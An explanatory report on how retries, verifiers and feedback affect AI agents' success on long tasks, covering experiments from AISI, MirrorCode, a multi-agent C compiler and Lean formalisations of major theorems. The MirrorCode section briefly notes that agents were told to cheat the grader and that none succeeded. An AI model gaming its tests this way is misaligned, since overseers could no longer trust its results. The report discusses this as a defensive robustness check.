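The calculation for step retries assumes that the agent can undo a failed step and try again. It can't do this after sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. If five of the twenty steps allow only one try, perfect checks and one retry on the other fifteen raise the task's success rate to 75%, compared with 95% if every step could be retried. Further retries barely help, because the five single-try steps cap the success rate at 77%. Only checks made before those steps could raise that cap.

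Saving the agent's own state doesn't solve the problem, because restoring it does not reverse what happened in outside systems, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out. A retry can then do damage by repeating an action that has already taken effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* measured how often agents repeated such actions. On a task that involved activating a customer's account, agents that simply retried after unclear failures did so in 20% to 72% of runs, depending on how severe the faults were. When a program looked up the account's state first, they did so in 0% to 20%.

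Agents also struggle to retry errors they don't notice. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that long tasks fail more because agents can't see their first error, and so can't return to it, than because errors are frequent. A final check that reports only "wrong" doesn't help much, because the agent needs to know which step to redo.

### Shared misunderstandings

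The formula also treats the check's mistakes as independent of the agent's. Suppose an agent misreads one request in five and tests its work against the same misreading. In those cases, the work is always wrong but always passes, so the agent stops without retrying. Even if the agent and the check make no other mistakes, the success rate can't exceed 80%.

Adding more checks of the same kind has limited value for the same reason. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates what happens when an answer must pass several checks that share blind spots. In one example, half of the answers are wrong and each check misses 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks erred independently, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be right. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between the checks, the figure is 95.3%, which means about twenty times as many errors.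 The wrong answers that pass the early checks are mostly ones that this kind of check tends to miss, so the later checks catch few of them. Any wrong answers that every check misses will remain, however many checks are added.

Iyengar found this kind of overlap in practice. When eight language models judged wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems, at least six of them accepted about a third of those answers. Replacing a single judgment with a majority vote of nine therefore barely raised the success rate. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the models' mistakes overlapped less, and the same change raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

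Han concludes that a different kind of check, such as one using a different model or source of evidence, is worth more than another copy of the same check. Environment feedback is an obvious candidate for an agent, because a server's reply doesn't depend on how the agent understood the task. But the agent still chooses which request to send, and it may choose one that can't reveal its mistake.

### Ord's constant failure rate

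The twenty-step example resembles a well-known account of why agents fail on long tasks. METR's researchers had measured how agents' success falls as tasks get longer, counting length as the time a human needs (Kwa, West and colleagues, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). They summarised each agent by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation: for every minute of human work in a task, the agent has the same chance of failing. The success rate on a task of length t is then

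$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-hour half-life would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a minute.

Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But an agent can have a constant failure rate and still recover from mistakes. In the example above, the failure rate per step is constant with or without step checks, but one retry per step lengthens the half-life from about 14 steps to 277.

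Under this model, an agent attempting a task five times as long as its half-life succeeds on average once in 32 attempts, and at ten times, once in 1,024. Even with a perfect final check, full restarts would soon require too many attempts to be practical, so progress on long tasks would have to come from a longer half-life.

METR's researchers had found that agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate predicts about three times. In February 2026, after seeing a new analysis of METR's data, Ord withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He now thought the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. On the curve he favoured, an agent succeeds about 16% of the time at five times its 50% horizon, which suggests about six attempts per success, compared with 32 under a constant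 rate.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. The curve of success against task length would look the same if the failure rate were constant within each task but some tasks were harder per minute than others, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote in 2025. Repeated runs of the same tasks can in principle separate the two explanations. Zhao found no evidence in these runs that the risk of failure falls within a task. For some of the strongest models, the runs gave evidence against a falling risk, but only under assumptions that METR's data can't test.

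How much retries help depends on how that 16% average is spread across tasks. If every task of that length has a 16% chance of success, about six attempts will usually produce one. Retries add nothing if the agent always solves 16% of the tasks and never solves the others. The real distribution is probably somewhere between these cases, but Zhao cites a finding that suggests large differences between tasks. In 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

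### The cost of a correct result

Cost-of-pass, the measure from METR's review, puts a price on retries. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it as

$$\text{cost-of-pass} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}.$$

At $2 per attempt and a success rate of p = 0.1, a correct result costs $20 on average. Erol and colleagues found that common methods of using more computing power on each answer usually raised this cost, because the success rate grew more slowly than the cost per attempt.

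The formula assumes that something recognises a success and that checking is free. If checking costs money, that cost belongs in the numerator. METR's review of capability metrics likewise recommends counting all costs, including the cost of running experiments. False alarms reduce the denominator to p(1 − m), because the agent discards some of its good work.

False passes don't appear in the formula. With f = 0.1, a correct result still costs $20 on average, but for every ten correct results the check also passes nine wrong ones, and the user can't tell them apart. If each wrong result causes $50 of damage, the average cost of a correct one rises to $65.

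Averages over many tasks can also mislead. For the agent that solves half of its tasks 20% of the time and the rest never, the cost calculated from the average success rate is $20 per correct result. The actual cost is $10 on the tasks it can solve. On the others, retries never succeed, and an agent without a firm limit on attempts would keep spending until the check passed an incorrect result.

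## How much correctness feedback adds to an agent's own judgment

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared agents that received correctness feedback after each submission with agents that had to judge their own answers. The difference in results shows how much worse agents do without that feedback.

### The experiment

The six models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), dating from May 2025 to March 2026. They worked on five benchmarks. On three of these, the agents could run commands and Python code:

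- Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 86 command-line tasks
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 programming tasks in existing software projects
- FrontierMath, with 12 very hard mathematics problems, which the agents answered by submitting a short program

On the other two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the agents could only think and submit. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields. McFadyen and colleagues used 100 of them, excluding multiple-choice questions because an agent with unlimited submissions could guess the answers. HealthBench contains medical conversations, and a grader scores the agent's replies against criteria that physicians wrote. McFadyen and colleagues used 100 hard conversations from it.

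With five runs per task in each version, the experiment came to almost 24,000 runs. Each run had a budget of between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.

On HealthBench, the correctness feedback was the number of points an answer earned. After each submission that did not end the run, the agent in both versions received the same instructions to consider whether its approach was likely to be correct and either refine the answer or try something substantially different.

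Unless feedback confirmed a fully correct answer, a run continued until the budget ran out, the agent reached the cap of 999 submissions, or the agent got stuck. Whenever an agent had submitted at least three times in a row without using another tool (except to calculate, on FrontierMath), a separate model compared the answers and ended the run if they all meant the same thing. An agent without feedback therefore couldn't end its run by declaring the task done, and if it was sure of its answer, it could only resubmit it.

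### Gains from resubmitting

The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose between the first submission and the end of the run. For HealthBench, success means a score of at least about 0.38 out of 1, the median in the experiment.

| Benchmark | Tools | Gain without correctness feedback | Gain with it | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
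| Humanity's Last Exam | No | +9.3 | +25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Yes | +12.7 | +16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Yes | +8.4 | +12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | Yes | +5.3 | +7.5 | 3 / 3 |
| HealthBench | No | +12.7 | +15.7 | 3 / 3 |

Resubmitting helped on every benchmark, even when agents got no feedback on their answers. Feedback made by far the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where agents got about 24% of questions right on the first submission and eventually reached about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they started at about 53% and reached about 66% without feedback and 69% with it.

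Those were the only two benchmarks on which feedback had a statistically significant effect on whether a run ever succeeded. On SWE-Bench Pro, the effect was smaller for newer models. On Terminal-Bench, the published figures imply final success rates of only about 66% and 64%. The four-point gap there looks larger than the one on SWE-Bench Pro, but the runs with feedback started lower, which must be chance, since the first submission comes before any feedback. FrontierMath had too few problems to support firm conclusions.

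Among the runs that eventually succeeded, feedback did not reliably reduce the number of submissions before the first correct one. On Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, successful runs with feedback took slightly more. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that feedback lets agents continue a productive search, which would add late successes and raise the average number of submissions. On Terminal-Bench, agents with feedback reached 90% of their total gain in 5 submissions, compared with 14 for agents without it, but a few late successes among the runs without feedback may account for most of that difference.

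Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, probably because the agents there had no tools. Being told that an answer was wrong was the only new information they received, and it let an agent with several candidate answers rule one out and try another. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, an agent could also run its program and see what happened.

The other two benchmarks don't fit this explanation as well. Agents on SWE-Bench Pro had tools and still gained a little from feedback, perhaps because the hidden tests covered behaviour that the agents had not tested. Agents on HealthBench had no tools, yet feedback added little. The feedback was a total score, so the agent had to guess which criteria it had missed.

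The correctness feedback was also imperfect. On Humanity's Last Exam it came from a small language model, GPT-4o-mini. When McFadyen and colleagues later compared this grader with two stronger models, they found that it had accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 right ones, about 12%. Agents were therefore sometimes told that a correct answer was wrong. Most of the grader's mistakes concerned the same few questions, so resubmitting the answer would rarely have helped. The very low false-pass rate matters more when agents can submit so often. By the retry formula's bound, k times f, false passes would add less than one percentage point over 13 submissions.

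### The grader as selector

Even in the runs without feedback, the grader, not the agent, selected the correct submission, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its submissions was right. Suppose the right answer is 12, and an agent submits 12, then changes its answer to 15 and keeps repeating it. The run counts as solved, although a user who took the final answer would have got the wrong one.

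Without feedback, an agent's final answer can be worse than its best one. This doesn't happen with feedback on the four benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, because the run stops at the first correct submission. The gaps in the table therefore probably understate how much feedback helps a user who receives a single answer.

In a secondary analysis, McFadyen and colleagues scored the runs without feedback by their first or last submission only, which they consider closer to real use. This lowered success rates on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where agents often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Success rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents that reached a correct solution kept it. The researchers give no figures for this analysis, but the SWE-Bench Pro result must refer to the last submission, since the first ones scored 12.7 points lower.

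SWE-Bench Pro is the study's best evidence that agents can improve their work using their own judgment. Their scores rose from about 53% to about 66% without anyone telling them whether they were right, and their final submissions were as good as their best ones. However, they got a prompt to reconsider after every submission, whereas an agent in ordinary use normally stops after its first. Some of the gain may come from this prompt, which a developer can give without knowing the answer.

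Part of the drop on HealthBench may come from grading errors. On submissions where two stronger models roughly agreed, GPT-4o-mini scored 17% of replies more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low. Each run received the score of its best submission, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average, but that holds for the average score of all submissions, not for the best score in each run. Some of the replies that agents "moved away from" may therefore have been no better than the later ones.

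A selector that doesn't know the right answer could recover some of the loss. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among submissions closed much of the gap on some benchmarks.

### How the runs ended

Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs ended in repetition on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench, where 66% did and the rest used up their budget. One reason may be that the rule for stuck agents applied only to submissions with no tool use in between, so an agent that ran another command before each submission could continue until its budget ran out.

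When an agent settled on an answer, that was weak evidence that the answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the runs without feedback ended with the agent repeating an answer, but only about a third contained a correct answer at any point. So in roughly two thirds of the runs, the agent ended by repeating a wrong answer. Some of these agents may have known they were guessing and had no better answer.

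Agents also repeated answers that feedback had marked wrong. Among runs with feedback, 46% ended this way on Humanity's Last Exam, 31% on SWE-Bench Pro, 30% on FrontierMath and 21% on Terminal-Bench. Another 13% on Terminal-Bench ran out of budget, compared with 5% or less on the other benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, almost every failed run with feedback stopped with tokens left because the agent had no new solution to offer. Even a perfect check can't help once p, the chance in the retry formula that the next attempt is right, has fallen to about zero.

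### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared a single run of 10 million tokens with ten fresh runs of 1 million each. They estimated both by cutting their recorded runs off at the smaller budget, and counted the ten short runs as a success if at least one contained a correct submission.

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long run | At least one of ten short runs | Budget from which ten runs did better |
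|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

On the three benchmarks with tools, a short run often ended before the agent had done enough work, so splitting the budget between runs helped only when the budget was near the top of the tested range. On the other two, an answer took few tokens, and starting over soon became more useful than thinking longer.

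Like any pass@k figure, the success rates for ten short runs assume a perfect selector. The ten runs appear to help most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where selecting the right answer is hardest because the agent has no tools to check it. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget would gain only 2.8 points even with a perfect selector, and a slightly unreliable one could lose more than that. A single long run needs no selector because it leaves one final version of the work. The figures also pool runs with and without correctness feedback, so they don't show how well either strategy works when agents have only their own judgment.

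On all five benchmarks, newer models benefited less from splitting the budget, although this is a rough pattern based on only six models. The pattern was clearest on Terminal-Bench and weakest on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, and so did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. This can happen even with a perfect selector because each short run gets only a tenth of the tokens. Newer models seem to use a long run better, presumably because they recover from more of their own mistakes.

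The trend for resubmission was similar but weaker. On Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, newer models tended to gain less from resubmitting because they solved more tasks on the first submission.

### Saying that an attempt failed, or saying why

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* compares a bare verdict with more specific feedback on OSWorld benchmark tasks in ordinary desktop software. In one condition, an agent that failed was told that it had failed and should try again, up to five times. In another, it also received two to four sentences from a simulated user, a language model with information about what the grader checked. The simulated user could point out a wrong value, file name or format, but could not give step-by-step instructions.

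In a third condition, the agent had no retries but received clearer instructions from the start, which a language model had written with the help of the grading program. For example, one task was to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to an existing table, using his Google Scholar page. The clearer instructions specified which citation figures to use and which link to copy. The table shows the average success rates.

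| Model | One attempt, original instructions | One attempt, clearer instructions | Up to five retries, told only that it failed | Up to five retries, told what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

The agents gained between 3 and 11.5 points when told only that they had failed, and roughly twice that when told what was wrong. GPT-5 did better with a single attempt and clearer instructions than with up to five retries and only pass-or-fail feedback. Claude did about equally well either way, and only Kimi gained clearly more from the retries.

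Specific feedback also made success more consistent. Each model went through the whole procedure three times. GPT-5 succeeded all three times on 45% of tasks with the original instructions and no retries, 56% with the bare verdict, and 63% with specific feedback. The corresponding figures for Kimi were 36%, 50% and 63%.

In both retry conditions, the grader decided when an agent could stop, and no agent retried without a verdict. So this experiment, unlike that of McFadyen and colleagues, can't separate the value of the verdict from the value of the extra attempts. But it shows a kind of failure that an agent can't diagnose from tool outputs or a bare verdict. An agent that reads the table back will see its new row, but the table doesn't show that the user wanted a different link. If the agent learns only that the attempt failed, it knows to keep looking, but there may still be many possible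 mistakes.

### Learning from failure without a verdict

Even without a verdict, a failed run may contain enough evidence for a better second attempt. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can use that evidence. For each model, the researchers collected tasks it had failed in all three attempts. The agent tried these again, and after a failure it reviewed its run and wrote down lessons, using one of three existing methods for storing them. It could see the results of its actions, changes in the environment and error messages, but not the grader's verdict. It then had one fresh attempt with the lessons available.

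On WebArena-Verified, a set of website tasks, between 3.5% and 15.4% of these retries succeeded, depending on the model and the website. On WebShop, a simulated online shop that gives partial credit, average retry scores ranged from 2.5 to 11.8 out of 100. The results are low partly because Zhao and colleagues chose tasks the models found hard, so the results aren't comparable with those from OSWorld. Some of the retries would have succeeded even without lessons, because a task with a 20% chance of success on each attempt still has a 41% chance of failing four times in a row.

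The agents often misread what had happened. Human reviewers found that Qwen3.5-27B had recorded something that contributed to the failure as a success in 28% to 44% of the updates to its stored lessons. The range was 20% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model. Wrong explanations of the failure were about as common or more common, at 31% to 53% for Qwen and 25% to 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one run, the agent had 30 steps to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent the first 20 searching ten drawers, then found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. In its lesson from the run, the agent praised its systematic search and recommended the same method for the future. Its observations were all accurate, but it received no verdict that could contradict its favourable reading of them.

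When Zhao and colleagues kept only lessons that people had confirmed as correct, retries improved modestly in all five setups they tested. Better diagnosis therefore helps, though less than one might expect from the error rates.

Zhao and colleagues also tried revealing the verdict to Qwen3.5-27B, along with details such as which required actions were missing. The model then did somewhat better on new tasks, but it improved much more when it could learn from successful runs. Letting it return to the environment to investigate a failure, without a verdict, also brought limited gains. They measured these effects on new tasks, so the results don't show how much a verdict would have helped a retry of the same task.

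Even when the verdict was hidden from the agent in this experiment, an outside program used it to decide which runs the agent should review and which tasks it should retry. An agent on its own would first have had to notice that it had failed.

### What tool feedback can supply

None of these experiments gave agents the same tasks with and without tools, so the contribution of tool feedback has to be inferred by comparing benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting gained agents 16.0 points with correctness feedback and 12.7 points without it, which is about four fifths of the gain with feedback. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the share was around 70%, although the grader's choice of the best submission probably inflates that figure. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share was only 37%.

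Larger token budgets show a similar difference. On FrontierMath, raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens added 11.9 points with correctness feedback and 11.4 without. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems, but they suggest that agents able to run code can use much more computing power without correctness feedback. AISI's *More compute, more capability* likewise concludes that extra computing power helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

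On HealthBench, agents also achieved about four fifths of the gain without correctness feedback, even though they had no tools. A high share can therefore mean that the agent's own evidence was good or that the outside feedback was hard to use.

Still, on software tasks with tools, telling an agent only whether its solution is correct appears to raise the success rate by just a few percentage points. Tool outputs already expose many of the mistakes an agent can fix, and agents told they are wrong often have no better idea to try. The feedback helps much more with letting the user know whether a run succeeded. On SWE-Bench Pro, about 31% of runs with correctness feedback failed, and all of those failures were known. Without it, about 34% failed, and most of those ended with the agent repeating a wrong solution that the user could not distinguish from a correct one.

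## Long software tasks that come with a reliable check

Some long tasks come with their own standard of correctness. An agent rebuilding an existing program can run the original and compare the outputs. An agent writing a formal proof can use a proof checker, which accepts or rejects every step. With checks this accurate, the false-pass rate f in the retry formula is close to zero, so extra attempts keep adding successes and wrong work almost never passes. The agent can also check small pieces as it works and keep the ones that pass. In 2026, agents used such checks to work for days or weeks on projects that would take people months or years.

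### MirrorCode

*MirrorCode* (2026) tests whether agents can rebuild 25 command-line programs without seeing their source code. The programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters, and cryptography and compression software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed the benchmark with METR.

For each program, the agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original that it can run but not read. It has no internet access and can't use other people's code libraries. A tool runs the agent's program on the visible tests without ending the session, so the agent can check its work any number of times.

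Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and on average 34% of them are hidden. The new program passes a test only if it prints exactly the same text as the original, including error messages. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test.

The runnable original is more useful than the visible tests because the agent can use it to find the right output for any input. If the documentation doesn't explain how an option treats empty lines, the agent can try it. But the agent still has to think of which inputs to try. If it never tries a date before 1970, it may pass every visible test and submit a program that gets such dates wrong. The exact-match rule also counts the original's output as correct even when it results from a bug, so the agent has to copy any bugs that the tests cover.

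An agent that can retry against a check for days has plenty of time to look for weaknesses in it. A program that only stores the answers to the visible tests will fail the hidden ones. Grading runs in a separate environment without the original program, so the new program can't secretly call it. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat for a high score, and none succeeded with the current setup.

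The budgets are far larger than usual. According to Epoch AI, many software benchmarks limit spending to $1–$10 per task. In the MirrorCode paper, agents had 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs, and no time limit. The leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed at most 30 million tokens. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days without human help, longer than the leaderboard would allow, and cost $2,600.

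When Epoch AI released the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with a solve rate of 56%, as The Decoder reported in *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* (2026). GPT-5.5 reached 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Stronger models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, have come out since.

The leaderboard uses a harder selection of tasks, so its scores aren't comparable with those figures. It leaves out the small programs, and agents must write each of the other 15 in two programming languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Agents try each task three times, and the score is the average share of attempts that fully solve the task. Unlike pass@3, this score doesn't depend on picking out the best of the three attempts.

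The best-known result is for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one for a rarely used command that changes date annotations. That is a failure under the benchmark's rule, although few users would notice.

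The programs are open source, so models may also have seen some of the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did, so it probably doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI says it can't rule out some effect.

### Why the largest programs resist

Every model in the June results reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, which generates identifiers, but none fully rebuilt any of the large ones. The Decoder notes that failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

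The strict pass mark accounts for part of this. An agent might write a program that passes all the visible tests in a suite of 2,000, of which 680 are hidden. If each hidden test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, the agent passes them all only about half the time. With a 1 in 100 chance, it almost never does. Larger programs have more behaviour to match and more rare cases that the visible tests don't cover.

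The token budget also affects how much agents can finish. The hardest program in Epoch AI's preliminary results from April was Pkl, a programming language. According to axisofordinary (2026), in *Links for 2026-04-12*, agents were still making progress on the harder tasks when they hit their token limits, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 could plausibly finish Pkl with more tokens. One would expect this with a good check, because a failing visible test gives the agent something definite to work on. Once all the visible tests pass, the agent has to invent inputs to find its remaining mistakes, and more tokens probably help less.

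Languages are probably also hard because the input to an interpreter is itself a program, which can combine the language's features in endless ways. Features that each work alone may still fail together.

### RE-Bench and visible scores

Agents working on the machine learning research tasks in METR's 2024 RE-Bench could see their scores, so they could check their own work even though the tasks don't require an exact output. Joelbkr recalls that METR's researchers thought the tasks were far beyond the models of the time, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and expected the gains from extra attempts to flatten out quickly. The first results perhaps showed a slight levelling off between 12 and 20 attempts, but more data showed that scores kept rising with the number of attempts.

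The score of a single long attempt typically leveled off. Further gains came from starting again and keeping the highest-scoring attempt, which a simple program can do.

Making several independent attempts and keeping the best one has diminishing returns. On average, the best of k attempts is better than k/(k + 1) of the results the agent could produce, which is 75% for three attempts, 90% for nine and 99% for 99. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes eleven times as many attempts. The method also can't produce a result better than the best the agent could do in a single attempt.

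A MirrorCode agent doesn't face this limit because it keeps improving one program. Code that passed earlier tests will still pass them unless a later change breaks it.

### A C compiler built by parallel agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a project of this cumulative kind. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has about 100,000 lines of code and can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three families of processors. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

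Carlini did not let the agents decide when to stop. Whenever one ended its session, a small program started a new session with the same instructions. An agent that wrongly judged its work finished did little harm, because the next session still had the failing tests to fix. To avoid duplicate work, each agent claimed a task by writing a short file to a shared folder.

At first, the tests made it easy to divide the work, because each agent could pick a different failure. This stopped working when the agents moved on to building Linux. The build is one huge job that succeeds or fails as a whole, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

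Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting system worked, the fault wasn't in the randomly chosen files. If it failed, the agent could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again, to narrow down which ones caused the failure. Halving the set each time would isolate one bad file among a thousand in about ten rounds. Each agent could now look for a different bug. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took further tests.

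A reference can check intermediate steps as well as the finished product. Carlini used this one to give agents many smaller checks instead of a single verdict on the whole system.

The agents wrote the code without active supervision, but Carlini put most of his effort into their environment. He writes that the check must be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem. He found test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes. He also kept the test output short so that it wouldn't fill the agents' prompts. Because agents would otherwise spend hours on testing, he added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests.

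The tests showed that the compiler worked on a great deal of real software. They were less useful for other qualities Carlini wanted. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produces slower code than GCC does with optimisations off. One component needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs compiled to over 60 kilobytes, above the limit of 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to fix several such limitations but only partly succeeded.

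Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code. According to the programmer and blogger Willison, Lattner was generally impressed and compared it to a competent textbook implementation. Lattner also concluded, more broadly, that writing code is becoming automated, while design and judgment matter more.

### Computer-checked proofs

A proof checker is an even stricter check than a reference program because it covers every case. Agents can't get a wrong step accepted by choosing convenient inputs.

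In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so the new work was translating the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

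Lean confirmed that the proof follows from its three standard axioms, and a second program confirmed that the final statement matches the one in Lean's main mathematical library. Readers can trust the result without reading the proof if they trust these tools and agree that the one-line statement correctly expresses Fermat's claim.

The project needed more than a perfect check to succeed. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of what they had proved and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after the researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that stores the theorems in a graph showing which ones depend on which. Any agent could then find an unproved statement that was ready to work on.

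Intermediate statements were another weak point. Lean can reject a bad proof, but a rejection doesn't show that the statement itself is false. If it is false, p is zero and every retry fails. The agents therefore usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* (2026). This check relied on the agents' own judgment, but a mistake could only waste effort, not put a false theorem in the finished proof.

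People supplied the goal, the one-line statement, the platform and occasional remarks about priorities, such as asking for a particular theorem soon, but they wrote none of the mathematics. The agents wrote it, though they built on existing Lean libraries and followed a published version of Wiles's argument.

Anthropic repeated the project with less human direction in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, by Martin and colleagues (2026). One lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher steering them. They used a third as many output tokens, and their proof was one-seventh as long. Some of these savings must come from the material they were given, which included 60 statements to prove (59 of them milestones), the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas that the earlier agents had already proved.

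*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.com, describes how the team divided its work. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The lead put aside 47 that the helpers thought too hard for the available time and moved almost everyone to the other ten, which the helpers proved in about 70 minutes. Later, around 750 helpers worked on the hardest part, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, and split it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. They finished it at hour 28.4, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

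One agent had earlier put the chance of completing that part at under 1%. The agents in the first project had also been too pessimistic. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for another major theorem would take one to three weeks, and they proved it that evening. The models that Lin and colleagues tested were instead too optimistic and predicted success in runs that later failed. A forecast is evidently a poor reason for an agent to stop when the agent has a reliable check and budget left. The 19 automatic reminders that encouraged the lead agent to keep going may have helped.

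### When the published argument is wrong

The company Axiom Math took on a much longer proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a complete version in Lean. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, had written about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

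People seem to have played a larger part here than in the Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues (2026), in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, published the initial plan they gave the agents. The work consisted of 108 milestones and about 380 small tasks, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

The agents couldn't just translate the published proof, because parts of it were wrong. Most of the errors were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious error was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. One of that proof's key claims is false, so retrying could never have produced a proof of it. Huxiu names a group that is a counterexample. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a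 workaround, which required a new theorem.

Unlike MirrorCode, which counts the reference as correct even when it contains a bug, Lean doesn't take the published argument as its standard. The agents could therefore use Lean to find mistakes that experts had missed for decades.

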